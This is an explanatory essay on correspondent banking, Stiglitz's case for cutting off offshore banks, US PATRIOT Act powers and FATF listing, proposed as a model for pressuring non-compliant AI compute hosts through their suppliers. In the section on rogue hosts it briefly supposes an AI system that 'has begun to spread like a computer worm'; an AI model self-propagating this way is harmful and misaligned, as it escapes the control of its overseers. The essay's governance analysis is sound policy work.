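# Correspondent banking as a model for cutting off non-compliant AI compute providers

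## Correspondent accounts, AI chips and compute hosts

In correspondent banking, a bank makes payments through an account at another bank, usually in a country or currency it cannot reach itself. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has argued that unregulated offshore banks exist only because banks in the United States and the other G7 countries deal with them, so they would have to comply or close if those banks refused. Suppliers might be able to put the same pressure on a data centre that rents out AI chips. Governments have only partly acted on Stiglitz's argument, even against banks, and a joint G7 refusal remains a proposal.

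### Paying in dollars without a US branch

Banks that hold accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can settle dollar debts among themselves with finality. A small Caribbean bank with neither such an account nor a US office opens an account at a US bank that has both. The US bank is called the correspondent, and its customer, the Caribbean bank, is called the respondent. *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by a committee of the Bank for International Settlements, says that at its simplest the arrangement needs only the respondent's account in the correspondent's books and an exchange of messages about which accounts to debit and credit. Most of these messages travel over SWIFT, a cooperative under Belgian law. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* notes that SWIFT is not a bank and holds no funds. A cross-border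 payment consists of several banks changing their books one after another, with nothing physical crossing the border.

Suppose an importer on the island owes $1 million to a machinery maker in Germany. The island bank keeps its dollars at one US bank, and the seller's German bank keeps its dollars at another. The importer orders the payment, and the island bank sends a message to its correspondent, which leads to the following entries.

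| Whose books | Debit of $1 million | Credit of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Island bank | The importer's account | Its own record of its balance at the first US bank |
| First US bank | The island bank's account | Its own record of its reserves at the Federal Reserve |
| Federal Reserve | The first US bank's reserve account | The second US bank's reserve account |
| Second US bank | Its own record of its reserves at the Federal Reserve | The German bank's account |
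| German bank | Its own record of its balance at the second US bank | The seller's account |

In a bank's record of the money it keeps at other banks, a credit lowers the balance and a debit raises it, the opposite of a customer's account. Fees aside, the importer ends up $1 million poorer, the seller ends up $1 million richer, and the banks in between neither gain nor lose. *Understanding Correspondent Banking Trends* (Grolleman and Jutrsa, 2017), an IMF working paper, also shows the typical chain with two correspondents in the middle. If the payer's bank and the seller's bank share a correspondent, the chain is one step shorter, because the correspondent can debit one bank's account and credit the other's without going through the Federal Reserve. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives a realistic example in which a customer in Azerbaijan pays a Belarusian fertiliser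 producer through two American banks, JPMorgan Chase and Citibank.

The first US bank can stop the importer's payment after the message arrives and before it pays the second US bank, which can also stop the payment before it credits the Germans. US law sometimes requires the first bank to do so. *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, describes a very similar case, in which a transfer from offshore passes through a US bank on its way to another offshore bank. If one of the parties is on the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US bank must block the money. This means the bank takes the $1 million from the importer but puts it into a separate interest-bearing account, where it stays until OFAC licenses its release or lifts the sanctions. The importer loses the use of the money, and the seller isn't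 paid. If the law forbids the transaction but no listed party has an interest in the funds, the bank rejects the payment instead of blocking it.

The duty to block applies to a US bank that is only passing the money along. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* applies it even where the bank has no relationship with the sanctioned owner's company and no reason to know about it. The bank's duty to investigate is narrower. OFAC expects it to investigate its direct customers, including who owns them, and weighs the circumstances when an intermediary lets a prohibited payment through.

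A US bank can also close the island bank's account, which ends every dollar payment through that correspondent, including the honest ones. The island bank then has to find another correspondent or use a nested account, which means reaching a correspondent through a third bank's account there. Nesting is an ordinary practice, and a small local bank may well go through a bigger regional one, but nesting also hides who is using the account. The minority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent a year on the subject and found, in *Correspondent Banking* (2001), that US banks rarely asked their foreign clients who else was using their accounts. One offshore bank was letting at least half a dozen others, none of which had an office anywhere, use its US accounts. But according to the Becker Friedman Institute, each extra bank in the chain adds paperwork and compliance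 checks and ties up money in advance, and once the chain leaves the Federal Reserve's books, there is a risk that one of the banks fails before it pays.

### Offshore banks, shell banks, the G7 and the FATF

An offshore bank holds a licence from one place to serve customers who live elsewhere. Under the slightly narrower US legal definition, described by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2016), a licence is offshore if it forbids the bank to deal with citizens of the country that issued it, or in that country's currency. Offshore banks are not necessarily criminal. The IMF's *Offshore Financial Centers* (2000) lists uses of offshore centres such as a multinational running its foreign-exchange operations through its own offshore bank and families protecting their savings from a collapsing currency at home, as well as tax evasion and money laundering.

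A shell bank has no physical presence anywhere and no affiliation with a regulated bank. To have a physical presence, a bank needs only a fixed address in a country where it has permission to operate, one full-time employee, business records on the premises, and inspection by the authority that licensed it. FinCEN once concluded that an offshore bank planning to put at least two employees in a Barbados office was not a shell. Affiliation excludes more banks from the category. Of some 570 banks with Cayman licences at the time of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' inquiry, most had no office on the islands, but most were also branches or subsidiaries of banks with offices elsewhere. About 75 had no such affiliation, and only some of those had no premises at all.

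Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a US bank may not keep a correspondent account for a foreign shell bank, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that its other foreign clients are not passing their access on to shell banks. An offshore bank can have an account, but it gets closer scrutiny. Refusing to deal with all unregulated offshore banks would therefore go well beyond what US banks must do now.

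The G7 is a group of seven rich countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. Their leaders have met since the mid-1970s, when France proposed the group after the first oil crisis (French Foreign Ministry, *France's action in the G7*, 2026). The European Union also attends. The group has no permanent secretariat and no legal status (Malay Mail, 2026), so it cannot order a bank to do anything. For the G7 to "refuse to deal", the seven governments must each use their own laws at about the same time.

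The G7 has had a more durable instrument against money laundering since 1989, when it founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards and assesses how well countries meet them. It has 40 members, according to the Bank of Mongolia's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. FATF lists China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among them, and Russia as suspended since February 2023. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations. Under one of these, published by its Caribbean sister body, CFATF, as *FATF Recommendation 13*, countries should make their banks learn about a respondent's business, reputation and quality of supervision before taking it on, and should forbid dealings with shell banks. FATF publishes lists of countries that fall short, but it cannot seize funds and says it does not take up individual cases. Enforcement is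 left to governments and, in practice, to the banks they supervise.

### AI chips and the companies that rent them out

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple multiplications at the same time. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of such multiplications. Nvidia, in California, designs the best-known chips. AMD, also American, sells a competing line, Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Nvidia and AMD have no chip factories of their own, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes their processors. A few Korean and American firms supply the memory that sits beside the processors, and companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro assemble the parts into servers. A handful of firms dominate several of these steps.

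The servers end up with a compute host, a company that runs AI chips in a data centre and sells their use to others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the host as an intermediary in the supply chain that houses chips in bulk, adds land, power, cooling and network connections, and sells remote access. Training a large model requires many chips in one place. In 2024 it took thousands to tens of thousands, and the largest sites have since passed a hundred thousand.

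The customer rents time on the host's chips, which stay in the host's building. It logs in over the internet, loads its own code and data, and pays based on how many chips it uses and for how many hours. Paying for answers from a ready-made model is a different product, which Heim and colleagues leave out of their definition. The host knows who pays the bill and how hard the machines are working, which is probably enough to tell training a large model from running one and to estimate how much computing the job has used. To see what data went into the training, the host would need access to the customer's code and files.

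A cut-off would affect different kinds of compute hosts differently. The large cloud platforms, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and, in China, Alibaba and Tencent, sell storage, databases and many other services besides AI chips, and the biggest can afford to design their own chips. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius do little except rent out AI chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, so they are much more like the island bank. Resellers sell capacity in machines that belong to someone else, and marketplaces such as Vast.ai similarly let owners put their machines up for rent.

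Reselling is the compute equivalent of a nested account, since the owner of the chips may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. A reseller is also the closest equivalent to a shell bank, because it can be just a website and a contract, while a data centre needs a physical site and a lot of power.

Heim and colleagues also use the banking comparison, but they apply it one level lower, to hosts and their customers. They want hosts, like banks, to keep records, check who their customers are, and cut off those who break the rules. They add that far fewer hosts can serve the most advanced AI developers than there are banks. Stiglitz's argument applies to a host that refuses these duties. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that its scheme depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest, but it leaves the international side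 largely to later research. Pressure from the suppliers a host needs, such as chip designers, server makers, cloud platforms, network carriers and lenders, is one possible way to fill that gap.

### Export controls and chokepoints

Export control is the main legal lever over those suppliers today. Under US rules, a company may need government permission, called an export licence, to send an item abroad, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. The controls still apply after goods leave the US. If a distributor in Singapore sends a restricted chip to a third country, that is a re-export and can need a US licence. Some chips made abroad with American technology come under the same rules. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of companies that nobody may supply with controlled goods without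 a licence, and for many of them it presumes it will refuse one. These rules were developed for goods that are physically moved, which doesn't happen when someone rents a chip over the internet. The US remote access rule of November 2026 is an attempt to deal with that.

A chokepoint here means a supplier, or small group of suppliers, that the target cannot replace and a government can compel. US banks come close to meeting both conditions for dollar payments, because they hold the accounts at the Federal Reserve and US regulators can punish them. Some suppliers meet only one condition. An American maker of server racks has to obey US law, but a host it cuts off can buy racks elsewhere. A Chinese host that has built everything around Huawei's chips may find Huawei very hard to replace, but the US government cannot make Huawei stop selling to it.

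"Cannot replace" is a matter of degree, as the nested accounts show. An island bank that loses its correspondent may still move dollars, but more slowly and at a higher price, so in practice it matters whether the detour costs more than compliance would. However the term is defined, the two trades also differ because the bank needs its correspondent again for the next payment, while a host that already has its chips can keep running them after the designer cuts it off.

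### What a "rogue" host has done

People who want to cut off rogue data centres can have at least three different offences in mind. The clearest is breaking export law, either by obtaining chips without the required licence or by passing them to a company on the Entity List. The evidence is where the chips physically are and who sent them. But the law is usually American, and a host in another country may not have broken its own country's law.

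Hiding customers is closer to what the FATF worries about. A host that skips its know-your-customer check has not established who is renting, who owns the renter or what the computing is for. Skipping the check is an offence only where the check is compulsory. The United States began to require checks on foreign customers under a 2023 executive order, which Heim and colleagues took as their case study, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

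Ignoring safety rules is the hardest of the three to define. A host might run a model that lacks a required licence, or keep running a system that has begun to spread like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues give both as examples of when a host should intervene. Most AI law so far, including the European Union's AI Act, places duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI systems and has few rules for the data centres that run them. A supplier asked to cut off a host on this ground would have no equivalent of the FATF's recommendations to judge it against. The host might also have bought every chip legally and know exactly who its customers are.

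## The claim that offshore banks depend on mainstream banks

Stiglitz, a former chairman of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and former chief economist of the World Bank, was already making this argument in June 2001. He said that if the United States, Britain and the major G7 banks refused to deal with offshore centres that ignored G7 banking rules, "these banks could not exist" (Lucy Komisar, *After Dirty Air, Dirty Money*, 2001).

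Stiglitz has repeated the claim for more than twenty years, but the countries involved vary. Tax Justice Network's *How to change the world in one easy step* (2007) quotes a version in which the United States acts alone and forbids American banks to do business with any bank in a jurisdiction that has not signed up to basic transparency codes. He also gave the G7 version in a video interview with the network's American branch, according to Cayman News Service's *Economist calls for tax havens to be closed down*. In a 2008 interview, summarised in Tax Justice Network's *Stiglitz calls for tax havens to be closed down* (2008), he wanted coordinated action worldwide, because pressure on Liechtenstein or Monaco alone might just move the money to other havens. At a journalism conference in 2025 he named only the United States and Britain, according to GIJN's *Nobel Laureate Urges Journalists to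 Investigate the Systems and Enablers*.

The proposals also differ in whether they target individual banks or whole jurisdictions. At the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2016, Stiglitz proposed refusing a correspondent account to any bank that was not "a compliant client bank", as Komisar reported in *Ban offshore banks with account secrecy from US correspondent accounts* (2016). That rule would let a careful bank in a badly run haven keep its account, whereas the 2007 version would cut off every bank there. The 2007 version is harsher, but it puts the pressure on the government that writes the secrecy laws, which no single bank can change.

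Stiglitz and Mark Pieth, a Swiss professor of criminal law, made the longest statement of this claim in November 2016. Both had joined a committee that Panama's president set up after the Panama Papers, a leak of files from a Panamanian law firm that created offshore companies. They said they resigned that August because the government would not guarantee to publish their findings. The government blamed "internal differences", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Experts who quit Panama's transparency commission produce their own report* (2016).

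In *Overcoming the Shadow Economy* (2016), Stiglitz and Pieth compared secrecy havens to carriers of a contagious disease and proposed a quarantine. Cooperating countries would forbid their citizens to hold accounts in a non-cooperative jurisdiction, or to be shareholders, directors or trustees of anything set up there. They would also forbid their banks to have correspondent relationships, or any other dealings, with financial institutions there, and a bank that broke the rule would lose its licence. Stiglitz and Pieth thought the major powers could get their way "simply by threatening" to cut off access.

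### The premises

Put together from these versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. An offshore bank needs dollars or another major currency to serve its customers abroad.
2. It can get them only through banks in a few rich countries.
3. The governments of those countries can order their banks to stop.
4. The offshore bank has no other route that would do the job.
5. So offshore banks that ignore the rules survive because those governments allow it.

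The conclusion is about what G7 governments could do if they chose to. In his 2007 remarks, Stiglitz said the Bush administration had shown that it could stop bank secrecy but had chosen to do so only for terrorism and North Korea. Closing the banks would also not necessarily close the havens. Tax Justice Network agreed with him about banks but pointed out that in places such as Jersey, secrecy about who owns companies, trusts and foundations is the larger problem.

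In October 2001, Congress gave the US government much of the power described in the third premise. The other premises concern how offshore banks work, and the best evidence on them dates from just before then.

### What the Senate investigators found

In February 2001, Senator Carl Levin's minority staff on the Senate subcommittee published ten case histories covering eleven foreign banks, nearly all with offshore licences. The staff also interviewed the former owner of a twelfth bank, subpoenaed documents from 19 US banks, and surveyed 20 banks, half of them foreign-owned, that offered correspondent services in the United States.

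Every foreign bank the Senate staff interviewed said it could not function without its correspondents. These banks kept virtually all their money in correspondent accounts and used those accounts for virtually all their outside business. Some ran their ledgers on software the correspondent supplied. Others waited for the correspondent's monthly statement to find out what their clients had paid in. A former offshore banker told the staff that Washington should ban these accounts if it wanted to get rid of offshore banks, because the banks "would die" without them.

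The fullest account came from John Mathewson, an American who had run Guardian Bank and Trust in the Cayman Islands and later pleaded guilty to money laundering. Guardian had more than 1,000 clients, 95% of them from the United States, and Mathewson thought all of them were evading tax. A client typically bought a ready-made company from the bank for $8,000, including the first year's management fee, and held the account in the company's name. To make a deposit, the client wrote a cheque to Guardian or one of its companies and wrapped it in a plain sheet of paper with the account number on it, so the number never appeared on the cheque. Guardian sent the cheques by courier, 50 to 100 at a time, to a correspondent bank in the United States.

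The money then stayed in the correspondent accounts. Guardian might earn 6% on the pooled balance and pay its clients 5%. The only record of which client owned what was an encrypted ledger on computers in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law protected it. Clients spent their money with a Visa card in the company's name, or had Guardian pay a bill with cheques drawn on its US account. For a $40,000 car, Guardian would send five or six cheques, each under $10,000, to avoid triggering a currency report. When the Cayman authorities closed the bank in 1995, it had about $150 million in its correspondent accounts.

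A bank like this almost certainly depended on mainstream banks, since it kept only its office and its ledger offshore. But the staff had picked their cases from American money-laundering prosecutions, so they were bound to find banks that Americans used and that dealt mostly in dollars. They estimated that there were about 4,000 offshore banks in the world, with nearly $5 trillion in assets. Eleven case histories and one confession aren't enough to show that all of these banks would have collapsed without US accounts.

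Many offshore banks also did not depend on mainstream banks in the way Guardian did, because they were part of one. In July 2001 the Manhattan District Attorney, Robert Morgenthau, told the subcommittee that depositors held more than $800 billion in Grand Cayman, over twice the deposits of all the banks in New York City, and that 47 of the world's 50 largest banks had Cayman licences (*Testimony of Robert M. Morgenthau*, 2001). The US government can reach the Cayman branch of a big New York bank even more easily than a bank like Guardian, because it can act through the head office. But refusing to deal with such branches would mean American, British and French banks giving up business of their own.

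The second premise, that only a few banks provide the access, needs rewording. The business was concentrated, with the five largest US correspondents holding about half of the $34.9 billion in correspondent balances at the top 75 in mid-1999. But a small offshore bank still had many correspondents to choose from. Guardian at various times held accounts with seven banks in the United States and others in Guernsey, Toronto and the Cayman Islands themselves, and Mathewson could not remember any US bank turning it down. All these correspondents ultimately relied on banks under US law for dollars. The premise therefore holds if it refers to a small number of governments rather than banks, and that is the version Stiglitz's argument needs.

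### Banks that did not know their customers

A government order to refuse certain customers achieves little if banks don't know who their customers are. In 2001 they often didn't, and most US banks accepted a foreign banking licence as sufficient proof of good standing. Mathewson said that he filled in a simple form and his accounts opened within days, and that he couldn't recall any banker visiting Guardian first.

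US banks checked foreign banks least carefully when they weren't lending to them. A US bank that lent money to a foreign bank would look into that bank's management, finances and reputation. If it only moved the foreign bank's money for a fee, it usually skipped these checks because it had no money at risk, even though moving money is the service a launderer wants. Security Bank in Miami had concerns about British Trade and Commerce Bank, in Dominica, and refused it credit, but kept handling its wire transfers. For almost two years, Security Bank did not review $50 million of those transfers for suspicious activity.

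Staffing and pay also weakened banks' oversight of correspondent accounts. One US bank had 31 managers for 2,975 correspondent relationships. Some banks paid such managers by the number of accounts they opened or the money the accounts brought in, and few rewarded anyone for closing one. Citibank kept an account open for M.A. Bank, a shell bank with a Cayman licence, after US agents froze $7.7 million in it as suspected drug money, and hundreds of millions of dollars more passed through the account.

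The banks' descriptions of their own policies were also unreliable. Of the 18 banks that answered the question, 12 said they would not open an account for a bank with no physical presence, and nine said the same of offshore banks. Two banks changed their answers when the staff showed them that they already had such customers. Another said in an interview that it would "never" take a bank in Vanuatu, although it had had one as a customer for years.

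### Nested accounts as a way round

Nested accounts, in which a bank uses another bank's correspondent account, test the premise that offshore banks have no other route. The staff found many cases in which a bank was using a US correspondent that had refused it or probably would have.

| Hidden bank | Whose account it used | US correspondent | What the correspondent knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Trade and Commerce Bank, Dominica | Banque Francaise Commerciale, Dominica | First Union | Refused it an account in 1999, unaware of having already served it for two years |
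| Hanover Bank, licensed in Antigua and run mainly from its owner's home in Ireland | Standard Bank Jersey | Harris Bank International | Nothing; its policy was not to ask |
| Caribbean American Bank, Antigua, which existed to move the proceeds of a loan fraud | American International Bank, Antigua | Chase Manhattan, among others | A Chase banker knew that other banks were using the account and paid no attention to them |

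Joining such a chain could be cheap. One website offered a complete bank in Montenegro for $9,999, without "intrusive background checks". The offer included an account at the Bank of Montenegro, through which the new bank could use correspondents such as Citibank and Commerzbank.

So a refusal by one correspondent, or even several, did not cut a bank off. Stiglitz's argument still holds, because every chain in the table ended at a US bank, and a rule binding all US banks would have reached every chain. But the rule would have worked only if the US bank could tell who its customer was acting for, and US banks rarely asked.

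The case histories don't show whether an offshore bank could switch to another currency, because all the foreign banks in them preferred dollars and none had yet had to manage without them. A reader of Cayman News Service objected that Washington could only make life harder for American customers. That may well be true of a bank whose clients are mostly not American and don't need dollars, which is a reason to want the other G7 countries, with their own currencies, to join in.

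The investigators asked for less than Stiglitz did. They recommended barring shell banks from US accounts but only checking offshore banks more carefully. In *Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2001), Levin estimated that the ban alone would cut off all 400 of Nauru's shell banks and more than 50 of Vanuatu's. He also raised the possibility of barring offshore banks that no regulator examined or that had no US affiliate. He noted that the United States imports meat only from countries whose inspections meet its standards, and he saw no reason to treat banks differently.

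### Are the havens the worst offenders?

Levin's comparison assumes that the importing country has the higher standards. That assumption had some basis for banks in 2001, because governments earned fees from offshore licences and had little reason to supervise banks that could not harm their own citizens, so they competed for banks by requiring less of them. The assumption is much weaker for companies.

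Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a field experiment, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), to test whether firms that form companies for clients establish who the real owners are. International standards call for them to do so, and a compliant firm should ask for certified identity documents. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing its owners, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random, so that some came from an apparently harmless customer, while others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

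Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The experiment tested firms that sell companies and did not test banks, and a firm that asked by email for a passport copy might not have checked it. Even so, an anonymous company was a large part of what Guardian sold, and by the time of the experiment a customer was more likely to get one in the United States than in a typical tax haven.

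Stiglitz accepts this. After the 2016 meeting he told Komisar that Panama had higher standards than Delaware on many of these issues, and that misconduct onshore was as bad as misconduct offshore. Stiglitz and Pieth noted that more than 85 countries had signed an agreement to automatically exchange information on foreigners' bank accounts, but the United States had not. They wanted secrecy attacked "offshore and onshore".

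None of this weakens the claim that offshore banks are dependent, because that claim rests on who holds the accounts at the Federal Reserve, not on who behaves better. But it does affect what the G7 could fairly demand. A G7 refusal to deal with Panama's banks could force Panama to meet a standard that Delaware fails. Panama could not respond in kind, because its banks need banks in New York, while Delaware does not need Panama.

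### Why governments held back

Stiglitz said in 2001 that the havens were allowed to exist because they suited "some of the moneyed interests". The banks that would have had to refuse offshore banks' accounts were making money from them. Mathewson recalled that US banks were "delighted" to have Guardian's deposits. Large banks also ran private banking departments for the rich, with offices in places such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, and these were generally about twice as profitable as most other departments, according to Komisar. Citibank's private banking clients included sons of the Nigerian dictator Sani Abacha and the brother of a former Mexican president. American companies also used the havens, and by one estimate kept 31% of their multinational profits there.

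In April 1999 France proposed something close to Stiglitz's idea to the G7. Its finance minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, wanted members to require their banks to identify customers and report suspicious dealings with poorly regulated places. As a last resort, members would ban all transactions with those places. Strauss-Kahn told Komisar that the US Treasury Secretary, Robert Rubin, and other G7 leaders had turned him down, and that American bankers did not want to hear about it because "they all use the offshore centers". Rubin denied this account but would not explain what he had said instead.

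More modest measures also met resistance. Two senior Texas Republicans, Dick Armey and Phil Gramm, blocked bills against anonymous transfers from abroad into US banks after the Texas Bankers Association complained that they would hurt business with Mexico. FATF's first blacklist, published in June 2000, named 15 countries and territories, but Britain kept Jersey, Guernsey and its other dependencies off the list, and Canada did the same for Antigua, which it represented at the IMF. In May 2001 the new Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew US support for the OECD's campaign against tax havens.

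Stiglitz and Pieth see this as an unequal contest between a small, rich group that gains from secrecy and lobbies hard, and a much larger public that would gain from openness but has no lobby. Lobbying probably isn't the whole explanation, though. US officials had long defended their policy as a way to keep capital moving freely and foreigners using the dollar, and a government can believe that without being influenced by the banks.

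Cutting off a country's banks also hurts people who have nothing to hide. Stiglitz conceded in 2016 that there would be a debate about "collateral damage", though he thought the measure was worth it. He and Pieth had seen the problem firsthand in Panama, where poverty had fallen from 26.2% to 18.7% between 2008 and 2014. They wrote that losing correspondent accounts, along with other threatened sanctions, could deal the country's long-term growth "a crippling blow".

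## How governments make their banks cut off a foreign bank

The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended much of this resistance. On 26 October President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which included the ban on shell banks and the stricter checks on offshore banks that Levin had wanted, and a power to cut off a foreign bank or country by name. Most of these rules bind American banks, so the US government can give its orders to the New York bank that holds the account and doesn't have to prosecute or even contact the foreign bank.

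### Standing rules on foreign banks' accounts

Section 313 of the Act bans accounts for shell banks. To show that it has taken reasonable steps to comply, a US bank normally gets each foreign bank to sign a certificate and renew it every three years. The foreign bank certifies that it is not a shell and does not let shells use its account. It also states who owns it and who in the United States can accept legal papers for it. If the US bank can't get this information, it must close the account. The certificate protects the US bank unless the bank has reason to think it is false, so the ban depends heavily on foreign banks telling the truth.

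Section 312 sets the checks that US banks must make on foreign banks allowed to hold accounts with them. A US bank must consider the respondent's business and markets, the purpose of the account, how well the respondent's home country supervises it, and the respondent's record on money laundering, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). It must also check from time to time that account activity fits what it knows about the respondent. It must look more closely at banks with offshore licences and at banks from countries that the FATF has declared non-cooperative, if the United States agrees with the designation. For these banks, it must find out whether other foreign banks are using the account and, unless the respondent's shares trade publicly, who owns the respondent.

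For a breach of either section, the Treasury can fine a US bank at least twice the value of the transaction, up to $1 million. Penalties for a poor anti-money-laundering programme can be far larger. In October 2026 the Treasury announced that Bank of America, the second-largest US bank, would pay more than $1.21 billion for violating money-laundering and sanctions laws (Smoak, 2026, *Bank of America Pays Record-Breaking Penalty of $1.2B*). The bank admitted to "willful" violations, but in this area of law the word covers reckless disregard, so FinCEN did not have to show that anyone at the bank knew the conduct was illegal.

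### Reaching money and records abroad

Section 319 lets the US government use a foreign bank's American account to reach money deposited abroad. Suppose a fraudster deposits $2 million in an island bank, which keeps $5 million of its own in New York. US prosecutors can ask a court for $2 million from the New York account without showing that any of the fraudster's money went there. The island bank generally can't contest the seizure, because the law treats the fraudster as the owner of the seized money. The bank has to recover its loss from the fraudster's account on the island.

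The Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General can also subpoena the foreign bank's records, including those it keeps abroad. A law that took effect in January 2021 extended this power to any account at the foreign bank, even one unrelated to its US correspondent. If the foreign bank neither complies nor goes to court, the government notifies the US correspondent, which has ten business days to close the account or face a penalty of up to $25,000 a day. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day on three Chinese banks for refusing to hand over records about a North Korean front company. One of the banks had correspondent accounts in the US but no branch there.

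### Singling out one bank

Section 311 comes closest to what Stiglitz proposed. It lets the Treasury Secretary act against a foreign country, a foreign bank, a class of transactions or a type of account, and the Secretary has delegated this power to FinCEN. FinCEN must find that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that the target is "of primary money laundering concern". This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and FinCEN can rely partly on information it does not publish. FinCEN's proposal against the Swiss bank MBaer in the Federal Register (2026) sets out the procedure. Before making the finding, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, and consider how much the bank is used for money laundering and how much for legitimate business.

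The Secretary then chooses from five "special measures". Four make US banks keep records, collect information or report on the target's dealings. The fifth prohibits correspondent accounts or sets conditions on them. It requires a formal regulation, so FinCEN first publishes a proposal and invites comments. The Secretary must also consult the chairman of the Federal Reserve and consider whether other countries are taking similar action, whether US banks would be at a significant competitive disadvantage, and whether the measure would harm the payment system or legitimate business. The Secretary must therefore consider the banks' commercial objections but can override them.

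The MBaer proposal would have barred US banks from holding an account for MBaer. It would also have required them to take reasonable steps not to process payments involving MBaer for any other foreign bank, and to apply special checks to their foreign clients' accounts to guard against such payments. Under earlier rules of this kind, US banks also had to warn foreign clients not to give the target access. These duties are meant to keep the target from using nested accounts.

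Courts offer some protection, but they are slow. FBME, a Tanzanian-licensed bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, persuaded a US judge in August 2015 to suspend a section 311 ban because FinCEN had not followed proper procedure. FinCEN issued a new rule in 2016, and the judge upheld it in 2017. By then Cyprus had already revoked FBME's licence to operate there.

### Recent cases

MBaer was a small private bank with one office in Zürich. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, began examining it in 2023 and ordered it into liquidation on 6 February 2026. MBaer appealed, and a court stopped FINMA from enforcing or announcing the order. On 26 February FinCEN published its finding, accusing MBaer of handling money linked to Venezuelan corruption and to illicit Russian and Iranian business. The money allegedly included more than $50 million connected with Iranian oil smuggling, according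 to WilmerHale's *FinCEN's 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer and High-Risk Financial Crime* (2026). The next day MBaer withdrew its appeal and the liquidation took effect (FINMA, 2026), more than a month before the public comment period on the US proposal was due to end.

Pieth, Stiglitz's co-author, told Swissinfo that the Swiss handling of the case was an "embarrassment", while FinCEN had acted "brutally and quickly". But FINMA had reached its own decision first, after finding that 98% of the assets MBaer took in came from high-risk clients. Without the US action, the bank would probably have stayed open only for as long as an appeal took.

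In 2025 FinCEN also used section 311 against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. It proposed a ban in May and made it final in October, saying that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion in three and a half years, including money from online scams and North Korean hacking. In June 2025 it used a newer power over fentanyl money for the first time, ordering US institutions to stop transfers involving two Mexican banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector. This power does not require a proposal or a comment period. Mexico's regulator took over management of all three firms within days, and FinCEN twice postponed the order's start date. On 1 October 2026 FinCEN proposed to bar transfers tied to sub-agents of the A7 Network, a Russia-linked group that Iran had used to evade sanctions, according to Newsroom America.

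### How the FATF lists a country

The US powers let one government act alone. The FATF's lists are the nearest thing to a joint decision, and they apply to countries instead of banks. The process normally starts with a peer review called a mutual evaluation, and FinIntegrity says this takes more than a year. Reviewers rate how well a country's laws meet the FATF's recommendations and how well its system achieves 11 outcomes in practice. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists several failing results, including a low rating on six or more of the 11 outcomes. A member can also nominate a country because of a specific threat, as the United States did with Pakistan in 2018.

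A country that fails its review gets a year to improve before the FATF considers listing it. If it does too little, the FATF draws up an action plan with it, asks for a high-level political commitment, and puts it on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The FATF publishes its lists every February, June and October. A country that has largely completed its plan gets a visit from inspectors and then comes off the list. Countries with the most serious failings go on the black list, and the FATF calls for closer checks on business with them or, in the worst cases, counter-measures.

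At its October 2026 meeting, the FATF left the black list unchanged and took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026).

| List | Countries and territories | What the FATF asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, counter-measures | North Korea | End correspondent relationships with its banks, close their branches, and limit business with North Koreans |
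| Black list, counter-measures | Iran | Allow no new correspondent relationships, review existing ones, and restrict branches |
| Black list, closer checks only | Myanmar | Monitor business relationships more closely |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the FATF's findings into account when assessing risk |

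Only North Korea faces anything like Stiglitz's complete refusal. Even there, the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) warns that the country's financial connections with the rest of the world have increased. The FATF sometimes lets its deadlines pass without acting. In June 2026 it said that it would consider counter-measures against Myanmar if the country made no further progress by October, and in October it left Myanmar's status unchanged.

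Each government has to turn the FATF's lists into duties for its own banks. On 30 October FinCEN told US banks to consider the new lists when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). For grey-listed countries, the FATF explicitly does not ask for extra checks and does not want banks to drop whole classes of customers, though banks are free to be more cautious.

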